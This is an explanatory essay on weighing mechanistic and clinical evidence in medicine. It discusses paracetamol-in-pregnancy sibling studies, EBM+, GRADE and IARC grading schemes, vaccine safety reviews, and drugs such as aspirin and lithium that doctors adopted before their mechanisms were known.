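Paracetamol reaches the fetus. Researchers have proposed that it disturbs hormones, alters the prostaglandins that help the brain develop, or produces a by-product that damages cells through oxidative stress. But according to *Paracetamol in pregnancy*, the laboratory experiments used far higher exposures than patients receive. *A Noisy Signal?* adds that most animal studies did not account for the fever or pain for which people take the drug.

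This last gap matters because women who take paracetamol more often have fevers, infections or chronic pain than women who don't, and some of these conditions may affect the child. As Fortune (2025) points out, researchers cannot determine from medical records whether the fever or the drug is responsible. Autism and ADHD also run in families, and a mother's own traits may influence how often she takes painkillers.

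Sibling comparisons address the family part of this problem. Researchers compare children whose mother took the drug in one pregnancy but not in another. These children have the same parents and usually the same home, so if the drug causes autism, the exposed siblings should have higher rates of it. The table gives hazard ratios, meaning the rate of diagnosis among exposed children divided by that among unexposed children, with 95% confidence intervals for the sibling results. The figures for Sweden and Norway come from CIDRAP's *Tylenol use in pregnancy not tied to autism, ADHD, review shows*, those for Japan from *Prenatal paracetamol exposure and child neurodevelopment* by D'Antonio, Flacco and colleagues (2026), and those for Hong Kong from MIMS's *Prenatal paracetamol exposure cleared of ASD, ADHD risk in offspring*.

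| Study | ADHD, all children | ADHD, siblings | Autism, siblings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 1.07 | 0.98 (0.94–1.02) | 0.98 (0.93–1.04) |
| Norway, use for 29 days or more | 2.02 | 1.06 (0.51–2.05) | Not given |
| Japan | 1.22 | 0.86 (0.52–1.42) | 0.86 (0.64–1.16) |
| Hong Kong | Not given | 1.01 (0.93–1.08) | 1.00 (0.91–1.11) |

In Sweden the hazard ratio for autism was 1.05 among all children, and this association also disappeared among siblings. Siblings do not share a fever that occurred in only one pregnancy, but if such fevers were harmful, they would tend to create a false association with the drug, so they would not explain why the association vanished.

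These studies have weaknesses. D'Antonio and colleagues found no link when they pooled the sibling results for autism, but the Swedish study supplied 97% of the weight, so the pooled result depends almost entirely on that study. The Swedish records showed paracetamol use in only about 7.5% of pregnancies and probably missed many women who bought it themselves. Counting users as non-users makes a real effect harder to detect. The Hong Kong records showed use in about 43% of pregnancies, though epocrates notes that they covered only prescriptions.

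A Taiwanese study of 2 million births found no association in its overall sibling comparison, but epocrates' *Maternal acetaminophen study finds no consistent link to child neurodevelopment* (2026) shows that the results went in opposite directions depending on which sibling was exposed. The hazard ratio for autism was 1.75 when only the older sibling was exposed and 0.74 when only the younger was. A drug can hardly harm first children and protect second ones, so something connected with birth order must be distorting the comparison. If that distortion is equally strong in both directions, it cancels out in the geometric mean of the two hazard ratios, which is 1.14 for autism (95% interval roughly 0.93 to 1.39) and 1.00 for ADHD. The Taiwanese results are therefore compatible with no effect, but they are less reassuring than the overall finding of no association suggests.

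By late 2026 the evidence had moved further against the link. WSOC TV's *New review finds no link between Tylenol, autism or ADHD* (2026) describes a review of seven meta-analyses with more than 3 million participants, in which small associations approached zero in the better studies. Dolan's *The stronger the evidence, the weaker the link between prenatal acetaminophen* (2026) also reports that the associations shrank, though small ones remained in some analyses. The American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists still recommended the drug as a first choice for pain and fever in pregnancy, as did new guidance from the Society for Maternal-Fetal Medicine, according to The Highland County Press' *New medical guidance affirms Tylenol safety during pregnancy*.

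A Bayesian calculation shows why a plausible mechanism helped so little. The mechanism can raise the prior probability that the drug is harmful, but it does not make a confounded study more informative. Suppose it justifies a prior of 1 in 10. Ordinary cohort studies would find an association 90% of the time if the drug were harmful, but also 60% of the time if it were harmless, because of fevers and family traits. Finding an association therefore multiplies the odds by only 1.5 and raises the probability to 14%. Suppose also that a good sibling study would find nothing 20% of the time if the drug were harmful and 95% of the time if it were harmless. A null result then lowers the probability to about 3%. These inputs are invented, but an association adds little evidence whenever the rival explanation predicts it almost as well as the causal one does.

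A mechanism could have made the weaker studies more convincing if it had predicted an effect that fever and family traits would not produce, such as signs of damage in babies exposed to ordinary doses, whether or not the mother had been ill. The effect of prolonged heavy use remains the least settled part of the question. The Norwegian sibling result for use over 29 days or more is compatible with both a halving and a doubling of ADHD risk.

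### Telling an unknown mechanism from an excluded one

"There is no mechanism" can mean that nobody knows of one, or that well-confirmed science rules one out. Only the second is a reason to reject a good study's finding. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether the science rules out every possible mechanism or only the one somebody has proposed.

| Claim | What the objection excludes | What it leaves open |
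|---|---|---|
| Prayer in 2000 shortened hospital stays in the 1990s | Every route, since each would have to change the past | Nothing |
| A 30C remedy works through its original ingredient | Every ordinary chemical route, since none of the ingredient is left | Relief from the patient's expectations |
| Mobile phones cause brain tumours | Direct breaking of DNA by the radiation | Indirect effects on cells |
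| Unwashed hands cause childbed fever (as of 1847) | At most, a poison acting in a tiny dose | Anything that multiplies in the body |

It also helps to find the assumption the exclusion depends on and check whether anyone has tested it. Levy assumed that the cause was a poison. The doctors who thought bacteria could not cause stomach ulcers assumed that no bacteria could survive in stomach acid. By contrast, chemists have tested in many independent ways the assumption that matter consists of a countable number of molecules.

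A theory used to reject an association should also have made predictions that could have failed. Braun's thirty causes of childbed fever were compatible with almost any death rate, so a conflict with them gave little reason to reject an association. The case against a claim is also stronger when accepting it would mean giving up more established beliefs. Accepting Semmelweis's advice meant revising a list of causes, but accepting Bem's result would mean that effects can come before their causes, which would undermine the reasoning behind every experiment, including Bem's own.

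## Grading mechanistic evidence and combining it with clinical studies

Anyone who lets a mechanism count for or against an association, as Levy did when he dismissed Semmelweis's particles, needs a way to judge the quality of the evidence about it. EBM+ is a proposal for doing this openly. Its handbook, *Evaluating Evidence of Mechanisms in Medicine* (2018), extends two principles of evidence-based medicine to laboratory work: make all the key evidence explicit, and evaluate it by explicit methods. Experts on official committees already think about mechanisms, but nobody else can check their reasoning if it appears only as expert opinion.

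### The EBM+ procedure

Slightly simplified, the procedure that Parkkinen and colleagues recommend has six steps.

1. State the claim, including the population, the dose or exposure, and how to measure the outcome. If clinical studies already settle the claim, stop here.
2. List hypotheses about how the cause might produce the effect. The discussion sections of clinical papers are a good place to find them.
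3. Turn the disputed parts of each hypothesis into questions, search for mechanistic studies that answer them, and record the reason for leaving any study out.
4. Grade the mechanistic studies.
5. Grade the clinical studies.
6. Combine the grades.

Parkkinen and colleagues illustrate the search with probiotics, beneficial bacteria that might prevent tooth decay. An earlier review had found only three studies that measured decay itself, and twenty more that measured risk factors for it. It listed six ways probiotics might work, such as clinging to the teeth, crowding out harmful bacteria and producing acids. Parkkinen and colleagues then looked for reviews of these mechanisms and found four. One proposed that a useful probiotic must also produce little acid from sugar. Acid dissolves teeth, so a probiotic that produced a lot of it could cause the decay it otherwise prevents.

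### Quality and status

EBM+ grades a body of evidence by its quality and a claim by its status. Evidence is of high quality if further research is highly unlikely to change an assessor's confidence significantly, and of very low quality if further research is highly likely to do so. Moderate and low quality fall in between. If an assessor is 75% confident in a claim and learns that an unpublished study will move her to either 50% or 100%, her confidence is too unstable for the claim to count as established.

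Evidence should be graded against the research that somebody could do in principle. No one will ever assign children to breathe asbestos, but that does not make the existing evidence about asbestos any better.

| Status | Evidence required |
|---|---|
| Established | High-quality evidence justifies high confidence in the claim |
| Provisionally established | Moderate-quality evidence justifies high confidence |
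| Arguable | Evidence of at least moderate quality clearly favours the claim over its negation, or low-quality evidence justifies high confidence |
| Speculative | The claim fits none of the other levels |
| Arguably false, provisionally ruled out, or ruled out | The evidence supports the negation of the claim to the corresponding degree |

### What raises or lowers the grade of mechanistic evidence

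Assessors grade mechanistic studies on their methods, how carefully the researchers applied them, and how robust the results are. Agreement between independent methods raises the grade considerably. If an antibody stain and a genetic test both show that a cell makes a certain protein, the finding is unlikely to be an artefact of either technique. Agreement between independent research groups also helps, because groups with different interests are less likely to share a bias. Unexplained disagreement between similar studies lowers the grade.

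Researchers face a trade-off when they choose an experimental system. They can understand a dish of cells very well, but it is not much like a person. A whole animal is more like a person but harder to understand.

Gaps in the chain from cause to effect also lower the grade, though some gaps matter more than others. In a series of chemical reactions, the slowest reaction limits the speed of the whole series, so evidence about it is usually worth more than evidence about the reactions that follow.

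A likely counteracting mechanism is another reason for a lower grade. Dalcetrapib, a drug that raises "good" cholesterol, had arguably good mechanistic evidence behind it, but a randomised trial found no significant effect on heart disease. Researchers later reported that it seemed to help patients with one genetic profile and harm those with another. Parkkinen and colleagues thought this probably explained the trial's result. But in 2022 the dal-GenE trial tested the drug only in patients with the favourable profile. Of those who took it, 9.5% died of cardiovascular disease or had a cardiac arrest, heart attack or stroke, compared with 10.6% on placebo, a difference that chance could explain. A mechanism proposed to explain a failed trial needs grading as strictly as the original one.

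### The combination rule

Assessors combine the evidence in two stages. They first rate the claim that a suitable mechanism exists, once from the clinical studies and once from the mechanistic studies, and look up the combined rating in a table. The part of the table for favourable or neutral ratings is as follows.

| Rating from clinical studies | Mechanistic studies: established | Mechanistic studies: provisionally established | Mechanistic studies: arguable | Mechanistic studies: speculative |
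|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established | Established | Established | Established | Established |
| Provisionally established | Established | Established | Provisionally established | Provisionally established |
| Arguable | Established | Provisionally established | Provisionally established | Arguable |
| Speculative | Established | Provisionally established | Arguable | Speculative |

Mechanistic studies help to exclude confounding, while clinical studies show whether the cause still makes a difference despite any counteracting mechanisms. Moderately good evidence of each kind can therefore combine to form a very good body of evidence. Parkkinen and colleagues compare this to reinforced concrete, in which steel resists stretching and concrete resists crushing.

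The second stage brings in the correlation. The status of the causal claim is the lower of two statuses:

status(A causes B) = min[status(A and B are correlated), status(a mechanism links A to B and can account for the correlation)].

If the correlation is arguable and the mechanism is provisionally ruled out, the causal claim is provisionally ruled out. Excellent trials can establish both the correlation claim and the mechanism claim, so a lack of laboratory work need not hold a drug back.

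Giving a causal claim the lower of its grades for correlation and mechanism can be too generous. If the correlation and the mechanism each had a 90% probability and were independent, the probability of both would be only 81%. In practice they are far from independent, because a mechanism strong enough to produce a correlation makes the correlation likely. The rule is therefore a reasonable approximation, but an assessor should be wary when both claims only just qualify for their grade.

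Parkkinen and colleagues conclude that probiotics are likely to prevent tooth decay, but their own rule suggests a more cautious verdict. The review they relied on found too few trials to provide clinical evidence, so the correlation with decay itself is arguable at best. Under their rule, the causal claim cannot rank higher than the correlation, however well researchers understand the bacteria.

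### How GRADE differs

GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation) is the most widely used EBM system, adopted by more than 100 organisations, including the World Health Organization. Its four levels of certainty have the same names as the quality levels in EBM+. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high, and evidence from observational studies normally starts at low. Assessors lower the rating for risk of bias, inconsistent results, imprecision, publication bias, or indirectness (studying different people, treatments or outcomes from those of interest). They can raise it for a large effect, a dose-response gradient, or confounding that would have hidden an effect.

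GRADE has no separate rating for laboratory studies. Assessors can use them when judging indirectness, for instance in deciding whether lower cholesterol is a good sign that a drug prevents heart attacks. But unlike EBM+, GRADE has no standard step for raising the certainty when observational studies can't rule out a confounder and laboratory work makes that confounder an unlikely explanation.

The two systems are compatible, since Parkkinen and colleagues suggest using GRADE to rate the correlation and assessing the mechanism separately. But they object to one change in how GRADE defines its levels. The definitions were originally based on whether further research was likely to change confidence, but GRADE later dropped this because such research might never take place. EBM+ keeps the original idea, with levels based on what research could in principle reveal.

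### How IARC classifies carcinogens

Under IARC's current rules, set out in its *Preamble* (2019), working groups separately grade studies of cancer in humans, studies of cancer in animals, and mechanistic evidence. Human evidence is "sufficient" if the studies show a positive association and rule out chance, bias and confounding with reasonable confidence. It is "limited" if a causal interpretation is credible but the studies do not rule these out. Mechanistic evidence is "strong" if results from several different experimental systems are consistent and fit together.

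IARC organises the search around ten key characteristics of known carcinogens, such as damaging DNA, suppressing the immune system and causing chronic inflammation. It treats another of the ten, causing oxidative stress, with caution unless other characteristics accompany it, because many harmless substances also cause oxidative stress.

| Group | Combination of evidence that normally suffices |
|---|---|
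| 1: carcinogenic | Sufficient evidence in humans; or sufficient evidence in animals and strong mechanistic evidence in exposed people |
| 2A: probably carcinogenic | Two of the following, at least one of them from humans or human cells: limited evidence in humans, sufficient evidence in animals, strong mechanistic evidence. Strong evidence that the agent belongs to a class with a known or probable carcinogen can also suffice |
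| 2B: possibly carcinogenic | At least one of those three, without meeting the conditions for 2A |
| 3: not classifiable | Anything less |

Aristolochic acid is a good example of mechanistic evidence changing a verdict. It occurs in plants of the genus *Aristolochia*, which some herbal remedies contain. In the early 1990s, women in Belgium suffered kidney failure after taking slimming pills made with one of these plants, and many later developed cancers of the urinary tract. Because the plant contains many substances, these cases were stronger evidence that the remedies caused cancer than that the acid did. In 2002 IARC placed the remedies in Group 1 and the acid in Group 2A.

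Researchers had found that aristolochic acid attaches to DNA and leaves recognisable fragments there. They found these fragments in patients' tissue, and the patients' tumours contained an unusual kind of mutation that the acid also produces in experiments. In its review of 2008–2009, IARC moved the acid to Group 1, even though studies of cancer rates still provided only limited evidence about the acid itself. The mechanistic evidence was persuasive because it addressed the specific weakness of the human studies, which was that another ingredient of the plant could have caused the cancers. Another ingredient was unlikely to have left the same fragments and mutations in the DNA.

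Since that review, IARC has added 24 agents to Group 1. IARC (2026) reports that key evidence for most of them came from studies of exposed people that measured cancer or steps in its mechanism.

Strong mechanistic evidence counts for less without support from human studies. In March 2026, IARC placed the industrial chemical cumyl hydroperoxide in Group 2B on mechanistic evidence. *Carcinogenicity of tris(chloropropyl) phosphate, butyraldehyde, and cumyl hydroperoxide* (Lachenmeier, Arrandale and colleagues, 2026) reports that the evidence about cancer in humans was inadequate. In June, IARC also placed three phthalates, chemicals that make plastics flexible, in Group 2B. The mechanistic evidence for all three was strong, but the human evidence was inadequate.

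### Atrazine under both schemes

The weedkiller atrazine shows where EBM+ and IARC can disagree. According to *Carcinogenicity of atrazine, alachlor, and vinclozolin* (2025), a working group found limited evidence of cancer in humans, sufficient evidence in animals, and strong mechanistic evidence in experimental systems. IARC's rules put that combination in Group 2A.

Parkkinen and colleagues roughly equate both limited human evidence and Group 2A with "provisionally established", so the schemes agree at first. This conversion is generous because limited evidence does not rule out confounding, and "arguable" might be fairer.

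Suppose researchers established, from work on human cells, that atrazine's mechanism in people is sufficiently similar to its mechanism in animals. EBM+ would then raise the claim to established, whether it was previously arguable or provisionally established. But IARC would normally leave atrazine in Group 2A, because Group 1 requires either sufficient human evidence or strong mechanistic evidence from exposed people.

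IARC's stricter rule guards against assuming that a chemical affects people as it affects cells in a dish, since the body may break the chemical down or repair the damage. EBM+ also guards against this by counting mechanisms as similar only if nothing in people cancels the effect. But assessors must judge whether that condition holds, and evidence from exposed people would test it more directly.

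The schemes can also disagree in the opposite direction. Human studies might establish that a chemical causes cancer, and later experiments might show that it doesn't in several animal species thought to have similar mechanisms. IARC would keep the chemical in Group 1, since sufficient human evidence is enough for that classification. EBM+ would lower the claim to provisionally established. Parkkinen and colleagues reasonably think that such a conflict should reduce confidence. But it should also make assessors doubt that the mechanisms are similar, and if they aren't, the animal results are a poor reason to lower the claim.

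### The vaccine reviews

The US Institute of Medicine, which advised the government on health, used a different rule in *Adverse Effects of Vaccines* (2012). Its committee examined 158 possible links between specific vaccines and harms. It graded epidemiological evidence as high, moderate, limited or insufficient, and mechanistic evidence as strong, intermediate, weak or lacking. To grade mechanistic evidence as strong, the committee had to be satisfied that the vaccine had contributed to the harm in at least one patient, and it also needed clinical, diagnostic or experimental evidence that fitted a relevant mechanism.

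| Conclusion about causation | Evidence that sufficed | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence convincingly supports it | High-grade epidemiological evidence of increased risk, or strong mechanistic evidence | 14 |
| Evidence favours accepting it | Moderate epidemiological evidence of increased risk, or intermediate mechanistic evidence | 4 |
| Evidence favours rejecting it | High or moderate epidemiological evidence of no increased risk, without strong or intermediate mechanistic evidence of harm | 5 |
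| Evidence is inadequate either way | Anything less | 135 |

Either kind of evidence could therefore support causation on its own. In 13 of the 14 convincing cases, the mechanistic evidence was strong and the epidemiological evidence was limited or insufficient. The exception was the link between the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine and seizures caused by fever, which rested on epidemiology. The committee favoured rejecting a link between the same vaccine and autism.

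The committee accepted causes without good population studies, but this may not be a counterexample to the Russo-Williamson thesis, because some of the committee's mechanistic evidence also showed that the vaccine made a difference. The chickenpox vaccine contains a weakened live virus that laboratories can distinguish from the wild one. If doctors find the vaccine strain in a patient's infected organs, they have good reason to think the patient would not have had that infection without the vaccine. One such case provides almost no information about how often the harm occurs, but the thesis does not require knowing that.

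The National Academies, which had absorbed the Institute, published a similar review of COVID-19 vaccines in 2024. It again considered both epidemiological and mechanistic evidence. In most of its 85 conclusions, it found the evidence inadequate to accept or reject a causal link. It judged the evidence sufficient to establish that the Pfizer-BioNTech and Moderna vaccines can cause myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, although nobody had settled exactly how. The evidence also favoured accepting that Janssen's vaccine can cause Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder, and a rare clotting disorder.

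### Bias and selective evidence

Critics worry that mechanistic studies give assessors more room to reach the conclusion they want. The philosopher Jacob Stegenga argues that even ordinary EBM is "malleable", because assessors make many subjective choices that interested parties can influence. Mechanistic studies are more varied than trials and harder to compare, so adding them could make EBM more malleable. Howick complains that EBM+ does not focus on financial bias and therefore cannot solve it.

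Jones, Trofimov and colleagues have recently defended evidential pluralism against this kind of worry, and Williamson (2020) gives several replies in *The feasibility and malleability of EBM+*. He argues that more evidence usually narrows the range of reasonable conclusions, though he admits exceptions. Laboratory studies and trials also tend to go wrong in different ways, so a bias in one is less likely to affect the other. He adds that laboratory researchers often have different interests from the companies that pay for trials.

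These replies are convincing only if nobody selects which evidence to report. A company could run ten laboratory studies of a mechanism that doesn't exist and publish only the one that came out positive by chance. Public registers make this harder for drug trials, but researchers rarely register laboratory experiments in advance. Companies do sometimes get involved in mechanistic questions. Parkkinen and colleagues cite an argument that drug companies were largely responsible for researchers using irregular heartbeats as a stand-in for cardiac deaths when studying one class of heart drugs.

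Williamson discusses attempts to turn Hill's viewpoints into calculations, with weights taken from experts or from past IARC decisions. Such a formula would not remove the problem, because somebody still has to choose the weights or decide how far each past case met each viewpoint, and the mathematics can make a biased choice harder to notice.

IARC's precautions are a better answer. IARC removes assessors with financial conflicts of interest, sometimes mid-meeting, and does not let scientists evaluate their own studies. It also combines the ratings by rules published in advance. Williamson reports little disagreement between assessors of mechanistic studies, but acknowledges that this is anecdotal. He also cites a study in which EBM+ and a Bayesian method gave similar verdicts on whether the antibiotic amoxicillin causes a rare drug reaction. This is weak evidence against malleability, because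 the same team applied both methods. A better test would be to give the same studies to several separate teams and compare their grades.

### The cost of grading

Howick also doubts that grading mechanistic studies is practical, because the evidence is usually incomplete and the mechanisms are complex. Mechanistic studies are harder to find than clinical ones because databases index them less systematically. Williamson replies that IARC has completed more than a thousand evaluations, and he describes a March 2018 meeting that evaluated three chemicals.

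| Subgroup | Members |
|---|---|
| Exposure | 6 |
| Cancer in humans | 10 |
| Cancer in animals | 4 |
| Mechanistic evidence | 15 |

The meeting took about a year to prepare and lasted eight days, and the participants then needed more than a year to finish the published report. Williamson calls the effort on mechanisms proportionate, although more people worked on mechanisms than on the human and animal studies combined.

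IARC's record shows that mechanistic evidence can be graded systematically, but it is a less reliable guide to what a committee on medical treatments could do. IARC asks the same question about every agent, and its assessors look for the same ten key characteristics each time. A committee that considers a blood pressure drug one week and a treatment for tooth decay the next has no such list. Williamson concedes that he found very few examples of systematic grading of mechanistic evidence about treatments.

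EBM+ reduces the work of reviewing mechanistic studies by requiring a full review only when clinical studies do not settle the causal question. IARC reviews mechanistic studies even when the human evidence has settled the classification. If a drug had several large, consistent trials, a committee following EBM+ could skip most of the laboratory literature when deciding whether the drug worked in those trials. The committee would need to read more of that literature when assessing a rare side effect, because trials are often too small to detect one.

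## Accepting a treatment whose mechanism is unknown

US drug regulators accept drugs based on clinical studies alone. Since 1962, the law has required a company to provide "substantial evidence" from adequate and well-controlled investigations that a new drug is effective, but not to know how the drug works. Under the FDA's *new drug and antibiotic regulations part 4*, a company that contests a decision about effectiveness must show, point by point, how each study meets the criteria for such an investigation. The Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR) requires an older drug's label to note if its mechanism is unknown. However, according to *Computational analyses of mechanism of action (MoA)*, knowing the mechanism may allow a company to shorten or skip the middle phase of testing.

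*Non-clinical studies required for new drug development* notes that the FDA has approved many drugs whose mechanism or target (the molecule in the body on which a drug acts) was unknown. *Identifying mechanism-of-action targets for drugs and probes* (Gregori-Puigjané, Setola and colleagues, 2012) reports plausible targets for most such drugs, which the common databases had missed. Earlier reviews had estimated that 7% of approved drugs had no known primary target and up to 18% had no well-defined mechanism. The researchers compared the drugs' chemical structures with those of substances known to act on more than 2,500 targets, and then searched the literature. Only 13 FDA-approved drugs remained without a plausible target, and the number among drugs approved worldwide fell from 352 to 44.

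A plausible target is only part of a mechanism, however. A chemist may know which protein an antidepressant binds without knowing how that relieves depression. *Drug and Clinical Candidate Drug Data in ChEMBL* (Hunter, Ioannidis and colleagues, 2025) describes a large public database that still lists the mechanism of some drugs as unknown.

### Aspirin

The history of aspirin begins with willow bark. Vane and Botting (2003), in *The mechanism of action of aspirin*, recount that in 1874 a doctor named Maclagan used salicin, a substance from the bark, to reduce the fever, pain and inflammation of rheumatic fever. In 1897 Felix Hoffmann, a chemist at Bayer, made aspirin. His father, who could no longer take the related salicylic acid without vomiting, tried it with success, and a more impartial trial followed.

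Over the next seventy years, researchers found that aspirin and similar drugs interfere with many enzymes, and they proposed one enzyme after another to explain the pain relief. Vane and Botting give three reasons why these explanations failed. Inhibiting most of the enzymes required a higher concentration of the drug than patients have in their blood. The drugs that inhibited a given enzyme most strongly were not the ones that worked best against inflammation. And nobody could explain why inhibiting the enzyme should relieve pain or fever.

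John Vane's explanation did better. In experiments reported in *Inhibition of prostaglandin synthesis as a mechanism of action for aspirin-like drugs* (1971), he mixed an extract of guinea pig lung with the raw material for prostaglandins and added various drugs. The more aspirin he added, the less prostaglandin formed. Indomethacin, another anti-inflammatory drug, had a stronger effect, while morphine, which relieves pain in a different way, had little or none. Two colleagues, Smith and Willis, took blood from three people before and an hour after a 600 mg dose of aspirin. Their platelets released much less prostaglandin after the dose. By 1972 researchers had shown that the concentrations needed to reduce prostaglandin synthesis were within the range found in patients, and they had evidence that prostaglandins cause fever and inflammation.

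Not everyone was persuaded. In *The mode of action of aspirin-like drugs* (1978), Vane complained that M. J. H. Smith was "still nibbling away" at a theory Vane considered secure. It remains unclear why salicylate, which the body quickly makes from aspirin, reduces inflammation about as well as aspirin does, even though it was the weakest of the three anti-inflammatory drugs in Vane's experiment. Researchers have proposed several other ways salicylate might act but have not agreed on one.

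### General anaesthetics

On 16 October 1846, the dentist William Morton gave ether to a patient in Boston while a surgeon operated on a tumour in his neck. The patient lay quietly, and surgeons in London were using ether before the end of the year, without waiting for a controlled trial.

Around 1900, Hans Meyer and Charles Overton independently found that the better an anaesthetic dissolves in olive oil, the more potent it is. For decades this suggested that anaesthetics work by dissolving in the fatty membranes of nerve cells. In 1984 Nicholas Franks and William Lieb showed that many anaesthetics also inhibit a fat-free protein from fireflies, at about the concentrations that anaesthetise animals. Binding to a greasy pocket in a protein would therefore explain the correlation with olive oil just as well as dissolving in a membrane.

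Researchers now know important targets for several anaesthetics. Propofol and etomidate increase the activity of the GABA-A receptor, which quietens nerve cells, and mice with one altered amino acid in that receptor are much less sensitive to both drugs. Ketamine and xenon act mainly on a different receptor. Researchers still dispute how changes at these different receptors all cause unconsciousness.

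### Lithium

The Australian psychiatrist John Cade suspected that a poison circulating in the body causes mania. While testing this idea, he injected guinea pigs with lithium salts, and they became calm. In 1949 he reported that lithium had helped all ten manic patients he gave it to. His reasoning was poor, since the lithium had probably made the guinea pigs ill, but his observation about patients was correct.

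Mania comes and goes, so improvement in ten patients could not show that lithium worked. In the 1960s the Danish psychiatrists Poul Baastrup and Mogens Schou reported that patients relapsed less often on lithium, and critics in London called this a therapeutic myth. The Danes responded with a blinded trial, published in 1970, in which patients already taking lithium either continued or switched to placebo. Within five months, 21 of the 39 patients on placebo had relapsed, compared with none of the 45 on lithium. If the same 21 people would have relapsed on either treatment, the probability that chance would put them all in the placebo group is about one in 500 million. Chance is therefore a very unlikely explanation, but stopping lithium suddenly may itself provoke a relapse, which would make lithium look more effective than it is. A 2004 analysis of five later trials found a smaller effect,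 with average relapse rates of 40% on lithium and 60% on placebo.

Lithium inhibits several enzymes, and nobody has established which of these effects accounts for its benefit. Aronson, La Caze and colleagues (2018), in *The use of mechanistic evidence in drug approval*, consider inositol-1-phosphatase a strong candidate. Boge and Mosig (2024), in *Causality and scientific explanation of artificial intelligence systems in biomedicine*, point out that it is unclear whether each proposed mechanism produces the benefit or only side effects.

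### Paracetamol and metformin

Doctors first tried paracetamol in the late nineteenth century and then largely ignored it. In 1948 Bernard Brodie and Julius Axelrod found that acetanilide, an older painkiller, relieves pain because the body turns it into paracetamol. Paracetamol went on sale in the United States in the 1950s.

In 2003 Vane and Botting thought that a newly discovered enzyme, COX-3, might explain how paracetamol works. Researchers had found the enzyme in dogs, but later work indicated that the human version of the gene does not produce a working equivalent. Attention has since moved to AM404, which the body makes from paracetamol in the brain. In 2025 researchers in Jerusalem reported that AM404 also blocks pain signals in nerves outside the brain. Researchers have not settled how much each of these effects contributes.

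Doctors in France began to prescribe metformin for diabetes in 1957. The drug reduces the amount of sugar the liver releases, but researchers still disagree about which molecule it affects first.

### Howick's counterexamples

Howick (2011), in *Exposing the Vanities—and a Qualified Defense—of Mechanistic Reasoning*, argues from such cases that the Russo-Williamson thesis is false. His examples are aspirin, general anaesthesia and deep brain stimulation, in which implanted electrodes suppress the tremor of advanced Parkinson's disease. Doctors accepted these treatments based on comparative clinical studies, before anyone had identified the mechanism, so Howick concludes that such studies can be enough.

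Howick writes that people used aspirin for a century before anyone found its mechanism. The gap was 74 years by Vane and Botting's dates, but the difference does not affect the argument. Supporters of the thesis cannot comfortably answer that doctors should have waited, because surgeons would then have had to regard the effect of ether as unproven for more than a century.

Williamson gives his usual reply that good clinical studies can establish that some mechanism exists. Aronson and colleagues, including Williamson, apply this to lithium, writing that its target "is not known but must exist".

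Howick suspects that the inference is circular, because it seems to assume that there must be a mechanism wherever a trial finds an effect. He also thinks that Williamson concedes the point by asking for a mechanism "as well as evidence that C makes a difference to E", since a treatment that makes a difference is already a cause. This second objection relies on an ambiguity, because Williamson uses "difference" to mean only a correlation in his strict sense, which need not be causal. The charge of circularity is also too strong, because an investigator can exclude chance, bias and confounding without first assuming that a mechanism exists. But a mechanism inferred in this way still adds nothing to the case for the treatment.

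Doctors can most easily infer that a mechanism exists when a treatment's effect is large, rapid and repeatable. A surgeon can switch off a brain stimulator, watch the tremor return, and stop it by switching the stimulator back on. If the tremor came and went at random and was present half the time, the chance of it matching the switch ten times in a row would be about one in a thousand. If the patient and the assessor do not know the setting, expectation cannot explain the match either. Ether is an even clearer case, because people do not otherwise sleep through surgery. Aspirin and lithium are harder cases because headaches and manic episodes also end without treatment, so doctors had to compare groups of patients to be sure that either drug worked.

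Williamson also doubts that doctors accepted these treatments on comparative studies alone. People had arguably established that aspirin and anaesthetics work before anyone tested them in a systematic comparison, and background knowledge was important in every case. In 1897, Hoffmann knew that a close chemical relative of aspirin reduced pain and fever. But that knowledge came from watching patients, so it was mostly difference-making evidence. The more general knowledge that a swallowed drug enters the blood and reaches the tissues applies equally to drugs that do nothing, so it shows only that a mechanism is possible, and the evidence that one exists has to come from the clinical comparison.

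Howick's cases therefore refute any version of the thesis that requires laboratory evidence or an identified mechanism, but not Williamson's version.

### Three things a doctor may not know

A doctor may prescribe a drug without knowing that it has a mechanism, without knowing the details of that mechanism, or without having a correct account of them. After one small positive trial of a new drug, she lacks all three. In the cases below, doctors had good reason to think that a mechanism existed.

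| Treatment and date | Did doctors know the details? | What account did they have? |
|---|---|---|
| Ether, 1850 | No | None that surgeons depended on |
| Aspirin, 1960 | No | Several enzymes, none convincing |
| Lithium, today | In part | Several candidates, none generally accepted |
| Benzquinamide, before 2012 | No | A wrong one |
| Citrus juice for scurvy, 1870 | No | A wrong one |

Pharmacologists generally accepted that the anti-nausea drug benzquinamide acts on histamine and muscarinic receptors, but Gregori-Puigjané and colleagues found no direct evidence for this in the literature. When they tested the drug, it had no substantial effect on either kind of receptor. It did bind to dopamine receptors, which are an accepted target for anti-nausea drugs.

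A wrong explanation of how a treatment works can do more harm than no explanation, because people act on it. In 1747 the naval surgeon James Lind gave each of six pairs of sailors with scurvy a different remedy. The two who received oranges and lemons recovered fastest, and one was fit for duty within six days. Boge and Mosig note that people often call this the first randomised trial, although Lind left no record of assigning the remedies at random. The Royal Navy adopted lemon juice in 1795, and scurvy became rare in the fleet.

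Many doctors thought that lemon juice prevented scurvy because it was acidic. Limes are at least as acidic as lemons, and in the 1860s the Navy replaced Mediterranean lemons with limes from the West Indies. But lime juice contains much less vitamin C, and storage and contact with copper destroyed much of what it had. Few people noticed the difference, because steamships had made voyages shorter and sailors got fresh food more often. In 1875 a British expedition took lime juice to the Arctic, and scurvy disabled many of its men. Some doctors then concluded that citrus had never prevented scurvy, and blamed the disease on tainted tinned meat.

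In 1918 Harriette Chick and her colleagues in London found in experiments on guinea pigs that fresh lime juice was only about a quarter as effective against scurvy as fresh lemon juice, and that preserved lime juice was nearly useless. The discovery of vitamin C around 1930 explained this difference, why boiling ruined the juice, and why guinea pigs get scurvy but rats, which make their own vitamin C, do not.

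Boge and Mosig, who draw a lesson from scurvy for opaque medical AI, blame the long dispute over scurvy on a lack of explanation. That is only partly right, because the Navy had an explanation and relied on it when it replaced lemons with limes. Lind's result supported the use of oranges and lemons, not of acid fruit in general. A trial comparing limes with lemons would have exposed the mistake even if nobody had known about vitamins. Until someone understands why a treatment works, it is safest to keep it as it was when it succeeded and to test any substitute.

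### What doctors could not do without the mechanism

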